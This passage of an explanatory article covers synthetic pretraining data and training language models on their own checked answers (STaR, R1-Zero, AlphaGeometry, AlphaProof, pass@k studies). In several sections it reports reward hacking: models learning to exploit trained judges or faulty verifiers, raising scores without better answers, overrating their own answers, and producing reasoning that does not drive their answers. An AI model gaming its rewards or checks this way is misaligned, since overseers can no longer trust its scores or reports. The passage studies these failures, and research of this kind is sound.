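These floors may not contradict Dohmatob and colleagues' result that even a little synthetic data limits what more data can achieve, because their formula assumes that the human data follow the same rule as the test. Unfiltered web pages differ from the books, papers and articles in a typical test set, so they have their own floor. The estimated floors are also extrapolations from fairly small models.

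The best share of rephrased text in the pretraining mixture was about 30 percent. The best share of textbook-style text was often under 5 percent in small runs and grew with scale. A mixture with one-third textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds never did.

A newer and larger comparison points to a higher share. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They mostly trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, and averaged their scores on 12 tests. The best existing web dataset scored 13.77, and the educational web pages that they used as source material scored 11.82. Four ways of rewriting those pages gave these scores:

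| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

In these tests, performance peaked when synthetic text made up 60 to 80 percent of the mixture. The difference from 30 percent is probably largely due to what each group measured. Loss on varied human writing measures how well a model predicts all of it, while most tests consist of questions, so a model trained on many questions and answers has an advantage on them.

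Niklaus and colleagues warn about this themselves. In one comparison, the table format raised the score on a reading comprehension test by 18.72 points, which adds about 1.6 points to the average of 12 tests. On a test of common-sense sentence completion, the same format scored 7.66, compared with 9.25 for web text. Adding original pages to the synthetic text restored much of this common-sense ability.

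Correct content may matter less than variety. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 word problems from each of two generators. Every text from Alibaba's Qwen3 had a separate problem and solution, but only 68 percent of those from the similar-sized SmolLM2 had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text nevertheless performed better. Its texts were more varied, with the most common opening appearing three times, compared with 115 times in Qwen3's. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting tasks, so variety may not fully explain the result.

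DatologyAI, which sells data preparation, says its BeyondWeb method raised the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter models by 5.1 percentage points over Cosmopedia, Hugging Face's synthetic textbooks, and by 2.6 points over an NVIDIA dataset, according to The Decoder's *Reformulating web documents into synthetic data addresses the growing limits*. The paper *BeyondWeb* attributes continued gains at trillions of tokens to using many rewriting strategies. Niklaus and colleagues tested two of these strategies separately, and neither beat the best web dataset. They didn't test the full combination, so the company's figures still need independent confirmation.

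### Does the knowledge come from the generator?

Larger generators mostly don't produce better training text when they rephrase web pages, which suggests that rewriting doesn't work mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, text from an 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from a 3-billion one, but text from a 70-billion one was no better still. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit above 1 billion parameters, and DatologyAI reports that its gains started to level off at 8 billion. However, even a small generator may have been trained on far more text than the model trained on its output, so these comparisons can't rule out some transfer of knowledge.

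In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured loss on ordinary web text, which avoids the advantage that question formats give on tests. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text and added up to 32 rephrasings of each document. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, an improvement they estimate would otherwise require 1.48 times as much web text. Joining each document's rephrasings to the original in one long text raised this figure to 1.64. Inserting model-written explanations between the parts of a document raised it to 1.80.

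The generator, Llama 3.1 8B, was much more capable than the student model trained on its text. Kim and colleagues argue that this difference in capability doesn't explain the whole gain, because a student five times as large gained even more from the same generator. This evidence is only suggestive, since a larger student may also absorb more of the generator's knowledge.

A model can also write its own training material. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, had Llama 3.1 8B write questions and documents about the 265 texts that EntiGraph used, then trained the same model on them. Accuracy rose, then began to level off. Documents written by a 70-billion-parameter model were more useful than those written by the 8B model, but its questions were only about as useful.

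Combining the larger model's questions and documents worked better than either alone. Accuracy kept rising up to 700 million synthetic tokens and reached 67.0 percent. The comparison system, which looked up relevant passages before answering, scored about 65 percent. Even questions about unrelated medical documents made the synthetic documents more useful. Han and colleagues therefore think that questions teach a model both facts and how to recall them.

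### A generator that knows only what the student knows

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, the model saw the documents only after it had finished pretraining. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a generator that learned from the same text as its student could help during pretraining.

The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of web text. They then searched for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it, and trained the model to write the second document in each pair from the first. The model then wrote new documents, each based on one drawn at random from the whole collection. Finally, they trained a model of the same design on both the real and the synthetic text.

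In the smaller experiment, the collection contained 10 billion tokens and the generator added 75 billion. Every final model trained on 200 billion tokens in total, so one comparison model read the real text 20 times, while another read 200 billion tokens of different text. The larger experiment started from 50 billion tokens and trained each model on a trillion. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions:

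| Training text | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed collection, repeated | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| The collection plus synthetic text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Much more human text | 53.2% | 57.1% |

The synthetic text provided a little under half of the improvement that much more human text would have brought. In the larger experiment, it provided only about a sixth of that improvement in predicting general web text.

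The generator was not completely isolated from outside knowledge, because another company's model judged which documents were related. That model didn't write any text, so it probably passed on little knowledge. The comparison also counts only the computation used in the final training run, not what went into the generator. But in the smaller experiment, the performance of the model trained repeatedly on the same text had already levelled off, so extra computation probably wouldn't have helped it much.

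The gain doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because ordinary training extracts only part of the information in a collection. It treats each document as independent of the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that related documents share an underlying concept c, in which case

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two documents and the sum runs over the possible concepts. To predict the second document, the generator has to infer from the first what they have in common. Its synthetic text then passes this on to the next model.

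The gain also can't come mainly from extra facts. In the smaller experiment, an automated check found factual errors in 15.1 percent of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8 percent of the real ones.

### Phi-4 and its teacher

A student that beats its teacher must have learned from something other than the teacher's knowledge. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe such a student, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Its teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o:

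| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| Short programming tasks | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| Short factual questions | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the mathematics result, because Phi-4 also did very well in a competition held after its developers had collected all the training data.

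But Phi-4 learned from much more than GPT-4o's unchecked text. General synthetic text made up 40 percent of its pretraining tokens and rewritten web pages another 15 percent. The rest came from web pages, code, books and scientific papers. The developers also had models answer questions several times and kept the majority answer, which can remove occasional mistakes, as low temperature did for the chess models. They ran generated code to test it, and later trained Phi-4 on problems with known answers. Phi-4 therefore shows that a student model can outperform its teacher in some subjects, but it doesn't show that training on the teacher's unchecked text is enough to achieve this.

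Abdin and colleagues suggest another reason synthetic solutions help. A person who has solved a problem may write the answer first and explain it afterwards, so a model trained on that text has to predict the answer before it has read the reasoning. A solution written by a model is easier to follow, because each token depends only on the tokens before it.

Phi-4's low score on factual questions partly reflects its size, since a Qwen model with the same number of parameters scored only 5.4. A separate experiment gives better evidence about the effect of the training text. Phi-4's developers trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic data and compared it with Phi-4's predecessor, which was also trained on web pages. The synthetic-only model scored 4.9 points higher in mathematics and 12.1 points higher on programming tasks, but 14.8 points lower on trivia. Replacing half of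 its data with rewritten web pages reduced the trivia deficit to 7.7 points. The synthetic text apparently improved the model's problem solving but left out many facts.

### The value of a few human examples

Abdin and colleagues also found that questions written by people were substantially more useful than synthetic ones. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) measured the value of human examples more directly by gradually replacing them with synthetic ones in eight datasets. Ashok and May used these datasets to further train existing models to check claims or answer questions about a passage.

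Replacing up to 90 percent of the human examples with synthetic ones reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10 percent reduced it sharply. Adding 125 human examples to a training set of about 5,000 reliably improved the results. On one dataset, 200 extra human examples helped as much as 17,000 extra synthetic ones.

Part of the reason may be that the test questions came from the same human-written datasets. The synthetic questions were longer than the human ones and copied more wording from the passage, so the model could learn what the test would look like from even a few human examples. The experiment shows that the number of examples can be a poor guide to their value, but it is weak evidence about how much human text pretraining needs.

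### How far beyond human text?

Rewriting can easily produce more text than its source contains. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 on 100 chips to generate 486 billion tokens in about six days. EntiGraph's passages and new exercises can also state conclusions that no one had written down, such as the effect of the flood on Ada Finch. These conclusions are usually simple, and none of the experiments above tested for conclusions that an expert would consider a discovery.

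There is only weak evidence that rewritten and textbook-style text gives models abilities beyond those of people. Phi-4 outperformed another language model, but not the scientists and mathematicians whose work both models were trained on. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, synthetic text improved the model less than half as much as additional human text did, so it brought the model closer to what human writing can teach but not past it.

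Rewriting can do harm when the generator makes up facts that its source doesn't contain. One web page in that experiment was a review of San Diego coffeehouses that named Caffe Calabria the best and criticised the baristas at Café Lestat. The generator's new version called Café Lestat the best by far, praised its baristas and gave the number of coffee shops in the city as just under 100. The original gave no such number, and the generator had no way to count the shops.

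## How does a language model learn from its own checked answers?

A language model can improve by answering a question many times and training on the answers that a verifier accepts. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In formal mathematics, it is close to how chess and Go programs learned from their own games.

### The loop

The developer needs a set of problems and a verifier, which is often a list of correct final answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, at a temperature high enough for them to differ. The verifier checks each solution, and training makes the accepted ones more probable. The updated model then tries the problems again and should solve some that it failed before, which adds solutions to harder problems to the training data.

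Each part of this loop has a counterpart in AlphaZero's:

| Part of the loop | AlphaZero | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A model trained on human text |
| Problems | Positions from its own games | Usually a fixed collection |
| Way to improve on a first guess | A tree search before each move | Many complete attempts |
| Verifier | The rules of the game | An answer key, test suite or proof checker |
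| Training target | The search's move probabilities and the result of the game | The accepted solutions |

AlphaZero gets much more detailed feedback from its training than a language model gets from having its final answers checked. AlphaZero's search compares the possible moves in every position, while a language model's solution, which may be thousands of tokens long, is only marked right or wrong as a whole. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, training reinforces those steps too.

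### From STaR to R1-Zero

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *STaR* to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason step by step. They showed it ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They then trained the original GPT-J on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and repeated the process with the new model. Accuracy on separate questions rose from 36.6 percent to 68.8 percent. Training GPT-J to answer without reasoning reached 60.0 percent.

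The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer as a hint for each problem it had failed, and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning as if it had not seen the hint, which raised accuracy to 72.5 percent. In a separate addition experiment, a model trained without hints did badly on sums of a given length until it had learned sums one digit shorter.

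Correct answers can also come from bad reasoning. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures produced more of these lucky answers, and that training on them made the model worse and eventually made its written reasoning meaningless.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues applied the loop to Google's larger PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems, and kept at most ten accepted solutions per problem. Training on these solutions raised the largest model's test scores by about 6 percentage points in both subjects, more than training on human-written solutions did.

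Having several solutions per problem gave the synthetic data an advantage, so Singh and colleagues also compared training on one model-written solution with training on one human-written solution for each of about 5,000 mathematics problems. The model-written solutions still worked better, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would already write. But a second round of training on the coding problems lowered the test score, probably because the model had begun to overfit the small set of problems, which doesn't grow as the loop produces more solutions.

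DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then used the loop to train a model called R1-Zero without any human reasoning examples after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Simple rules checked mathematical answers, and test suites checked code.

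R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. If attempt i received reward rᵢ, its weight in training was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts at a question use the right format, and each earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its weight is about +3.87, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical, so the question has no effect on training.

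Over about 5 million attempts, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human contestant's score. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, though training didn't directly reward either habit. Pretraining had already exposed the base model to a great deal of human reasoning. R1-Zero's solutions also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek used thousands of examples of more readable reasoning to train its successor, R1.

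Rewarding only the final answer can leave the reasoning unreliable. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and tested whether cutting its reasoning short changed its answers. After training, the reasoning had less effect on the model's answers for 19 kinds of puzzle. For 17 kinds, it became harder for another model to reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. First training the model on a few good examples of reasoning largely fixed both problems.

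### Geometry without human proofs

A proof checker examines every step, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning can't pass. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on formal proofs, none of them written by people. Their program, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, pairs the model with a deduction engine, a conventional program that applies rules of geometry until it can deduce nothing new.

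To produce training data, the researchers generated nearly a billion random geometric diagrams and used the engine to deduce what followed from each one. Tracing a conclusion back through the steps that led to it gave a theorem and its proof. As in the earlier example of factoring 8,051, whoever sets the problem already has the solution. After removing duplicates, they had more than 100 million theorems.

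AlphaGeometry's deduction engine cannot add points to a diagram, which many olympiad problems require. For example, suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding the midpoint D of BC splits the triangle into two triangles with matching sides, so their angles match too. About 9 percent of the synthetic proofs depended on a point that wasn't in the theorem's statement, and the language model learned from these proofs which points to add. When AlphaGeometry attempts a problem, the engine first deduces what it can. If that doesn't solve the problem, the model adds a point and the engine tries again.

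AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the average for gold medallists. Its symbolic engine solved 14 alone and 18 with human-designed rules for adding points. One of AlphaGeometry's proofs didn't need a condition stated in the problem, so it proved a slightly more general theorem.

People still wrote AlphaGeometry's rules of deduction and its list of ways to construct a diagram. The system covers only part of mathematics, and its language could express only three quarters of the olympiad geometry problems the researchers considered. AlphaGeometry also never trained on its own solutions, so it shows what a program can supply without a model learning from its own checked answers.

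### AlphaProof and the proof checker Lean

AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's example of learning from experience, has nearly all the parts of AlphaZero's loop. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network, which reads an unfinished proof in Lean, suggests next steps and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search then tries the suggestions in Lean.

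A theorem prover needs many different statements to work on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. Few statements existed in Lean, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. It turned about a million problems into 80 million statements, with many versions of each.

The translator succeeded on only 60 percent of a sample of 50 olympiad problems. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because it is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. If a translation leaves out the word "positive", for example, the statement may become false, and disproving it is useful practice.

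For each attempt, the system randomly chose whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove a statement. Lean ran each step and rejected invalid ones, then checked the finished proof again for gaps and extra assumptions. Successful proofs and disproofs became training data, along with a smaller share of steps from human proofs. The system favoured statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, which kept the difficulty suitable, as an equally strong opponent does in Go.

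For especially hard problems, Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variations, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof trained on these before trying the original again. On past olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7 percent with a long search and 58.3 percent with this extra training.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. But experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants have.

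All of these systems used human material, though in different ways:

| System | Human text and proofs in training | Problems | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, everyday questions | Pretraining text and ten worked examples | Written by people | Answer key |
| *Beyond Human Data* | Pretraining text and a few worked examples | Collected from people | Answer key or test suite |
| R1-Zero | Pretraining text | Questions with checkable answers | Simple rules or test suite |
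| AlphaGeometry | None | Random diagrams | Human-written deduction rules |
| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and 300,000 steps from human proofs | Mostly translated from a million ordinary problems | Lean |

### Why judging has to be easier than producing

The loop improves a model only if the accepted answers are better on average than the ones it already gives. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference as the "generation–verification gap":

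gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers.

If a model is right 30 percent of the time, keeping only the answers that match a perfect answer key raises accuracy from 30 to 100 percent, a gap of 70 percentage points. To measure the gap when a model judges its own answers, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and kept those that the same model rated highly.

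Sudoku should suit this method, because checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, while filling one in may require trying many combinations. Factual questions don't have this advantage. A model that doesn't know who the mayor of a town is probably can't recognise the right name either. Results for three Qwen2 models partly fit these expectations:

| Parameters | Factual questions: accuracy | Gap, in points | 4 × 4 sudoku: accuracy | Gap, in points |
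|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The gap for factual questions was close to zero at every model size. On sudoku, the largest model's accuracy nearly tripled after it filtered its own answers, but the smaller models gained nothing. The smaller models did have a positive gap on school mathematics, even though sudoku is easier to check in principle. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the pretraining data contained many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku grids.

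They also used one model to judge another's answers. The gap grew with a larger judge but shrank when a larger model wrote the answers, because its mistakes were harder to spot. A judge that is good enough at the start may therefore become inadequate as the model it judges improves.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

If few of a model's answers are correct, even a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers can produce training data that is mostly wrong. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If half of 10,000 answers are correct, it accepts 5,000 correct answers and 250 wrong ones, so 95 percent of the training data is correct. If only 1 percent are correct, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so 17 percent of the training data is correct.

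Training on this second set would still help, because 17 percent is much better than 1 percent. Whether progress continues depends on the verifier's mistakes. Suppose that after each round, the model reproduces the mixture of answers that passed. If every wrong answer has a fresh 5 percent chance of passing each time, repeated filtering removes nearly all of them. But a test suite makes the same mistakes every time, so a faulty program that passes once will pass again:

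| Correct answers | If mistakes are random | If the same wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% |
| After one round | 17% | 17% |
| After two rounds | 80% | 17% |
| After three rounds | 99% | 17% |

In the last column, everything the model writes after the first round passes, so further filtering changes nothing.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse noisy rewards in reinforcement learning using the quantity

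J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

In their model, accuracy rises if J is positive and falls if J is negative. Noise slows learning but doesn't change the end result as long as J stays positive. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted verdicts, improvement turned to decline at about J = 0, as predicted.

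In the example above, J starts at 0.95. It stays there if the verifier's mistakes are random, but drops to 0 after one round if the same wrong answers always pass. Tests with artificial noise therefore make a verifier look more reliable than it is when a model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

If mistakes are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports experiments in which the verifier accepted 10 percent of wrong answers and rejected 20 percent of correct ones. One correction replaces a reward R of 1 or 0 with

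(R − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2).

Accepted answers then score about 1.29 and rejected ones about −0.14, so that correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. With this correction, average results on six sets of mathematics problems were close to those from training with accurate rewards.

### When the model is its own verifier

A model that judges its own answers can improve for a while without an answer key. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answer school mathematics problems, judge the answers, train on the ones they accepted, and repeat. The accepted answers were at first more accurate than the full set, but this gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. Some of the smaller models' first-round improvement came from learning the required answer format rather than from better mathematics.

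The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It rose for small k but fell for large k. They suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers, so training on their own judgements made those answers even rarer.

Models also tend to overrate their own answers. When Song and colleagues asked them to score their answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Requiring an answer to pass several kinds of self-check helped somewhat. For the largest Qwen2 model, the gap on school mathematics was 2.5 points with the best single method and 3.7 with three methods combined.

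Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reviewed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that models tend to improve most with formal verifiers and least when they rely on their own judgement. A model that rewards itself can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The studies were very different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier, but DeepSeek's experience is consistent with this pattern.

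Guo and colleagues did not use trained models to judge R1-Zero's answers because they had found that a model learns to exploit such judges during large-scale reinforcement learning. They used trained judges for R1 because it also had to learn tasks without checkable answers, such as writing. They used the judges' preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training could teach the model to raise its scores without giving better answers.

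## Does training on checked answers create abilities or only bring out old ones?

It can do both. In most experiments with small models, training on checked answers mainly taught a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. In a few, a model learned to solve kinds of problems it had never solved before, despite many attempts, usually because researchers gave it partial credit or a little outside help. People can already solve the problems in these tests, so the question here is only whether an ability is new to the model.

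### Counting successes over many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows what share of the problems the model can solve at all.

Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 1 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second:

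| Attempts at each problem | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 64 | 47% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants a single answer. But with 256 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer, the base model would probably solve both problems, while the trained model can only ever solve one.

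### Evidence that training brings out old abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared three Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion) with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The six sets of problems ranged from school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The researchers also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about images.

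The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a run of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those 20.

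Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at large k is less consistent than the gain at k = 1. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 ended between 2.1 points below the starting model and 1.2 points above it. On MATH500, an easier set of competition problems, all six finished slightly above the starting model. But every algorithm raised pass@1 by at least 13 points. This is strong evidence that the training improved accuracy much more than it extended the range of problems the model could solve, and weaker evidence that it shrank that range.

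Some of the gain in accuracy may come from better-formed replies rather than better mathematics. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and without them these models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies. Learning to finish with a clearly marked answer would raise pass@1 even if the model got no better at mathematics.

Distillation did extend the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by its much stronger model R1, and the distilled model scored well above its base model however many attempts both had. A model of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems, but here the extra ability came from a teacher. Yue and colleagues tested only one distilled model. R1 had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show where R1's abilities came from.

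### Why unsolved problems teach nothing

As with R1-Zero, a problem has no direct effect on training if every attempt at it fails, because all the rewards are then equal. This happens often with hard problems. For a group of G attempts, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)ᴳ. With a success rate of 1 percent and groups of eight, 92 percent of groups contain no correct answer, as Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. A group in which every attempt succeeds is equally uninformative. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as

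1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

A group of eight answers has about a 99 percent chance of including both right and wrong ones if the model solves the problem half the time, but less than an 8 percent chance if it solves the problem 1 percent of the time. The model therefore learns most from problems it solves about half the time, and almost nothing from those it rarely solves.

Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same parameters. Suppose most of the problems can be solved with algebra, but one needs a diagram. Every success with algebra makes the model more likely to start with algebra, so it draws fewer diagrams. It may stop finding the rare diagram solution before training can reinforce it. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model of training in which problems share a set of strategies. Once those strategies have become specialised,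 any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

Go programs always get a signal to learn from because every game has a winner. Yue and colleagues point to another difference between Go and language. There are so many possible texts that a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, so developers have to start from a pretrained model. Its attempts then stay close to what it would have written anyway.

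### Partial credit for problems with no successes

Longer training may help models gain new abilities. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the usual counterexample to Yue and colleagues. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that it improved a model on puzzles about two-dimensional letter shapes that its base model did badly on. But they note that such evidence usually comes from training on a large mixture of problems, which makes it difficult to tell how a model found a new strategy. Longer training alone is not enough, since it lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

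Sun and colleagues therefore used puzzles that the model could not have seen. They based them on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

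Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already received some training after pretraining, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, because the model produced none. Rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed led to some early progress but almost no complete solutions.

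Sun and colleagues succeeded by using the two rewards in turn. They first trained the model with partial credit for about 100 steps, after which it very occasionally solved a puzzle completely. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, or some 350,000 attempts, then rose suddenly. The final model solved every test puzzle.

This is hard to describe as bringing out an old ability. If the model failed in all 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. The test cases gave the training algorithm new information about which failed programs were closer to working. A sequence of easier tasks helps in the same way when a model is too unlikely to find an answer in one step.

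The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only some kinds worked. Training on puzzles about repeating colour patterns prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, while training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

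### Combining old skills in new ways

A new ability can also be a new combination of familiar ones. Park, Kaur and Arora studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 8 from 4, 5 and 12 with 12 ÷ 4 + 5. A program can check the result.

Park and colleagues removed every puzzle based on the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with the four-number patterns built from it. They then used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models on the remaining puzzles with three or four numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the missing patterns, first the three-number one and later the longer ones that contain it.

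Whether this ability was new depends on how one describes it. The base model could already write expressions with the missing patterns, but it very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. It had little or no ability to choose these patterns when they were needed. Park and colleagues leave open whether to call the result discovery or the strengthening of an existing ability.

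The models also improved on larger puzzles than any in their training data. With 32 attempts, the smallest model solved 2 percent of five-number puzzles before training and 68 percent afterwards. On six-number puzzles, it rose from 1 to 41 percent. The hardest patterns were ones like 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, where the model has to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out what to divide by.

Sun and colleagues found similar results in programming. They trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. After training, it wrote correct programs for 60 to 70 percent of problems in several combinations it had not seen, such as gravity in a moving container, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

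Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether a model needs to have seen any combinations of skills before reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning taught a model to nest functions like one that doubles every letter in a word and one that reverses the word. Applied in that order, these two turn "cat" into "ttaacc". But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if its earlier training had included some chains of two. Without them, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly found that practising skills one at a time did not teach a model to combine them.

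These results may be compatible. Human text contains many examples of one step feeding into another, and a model trained on it may or may not apply what it learned from them to an artificial task. A few examples of combinations could then be enough to produce the first successes, which reinforcement learning needs before it can improve the model.

### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues supplied successful solutions to problems that a model rarely or never solved. They found these problems by having the model attempt each training problem 256 times. A teacher model then wrote solutions to a few of these problems, and the model trained on them before ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this process three times with each of five models, using only 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round.

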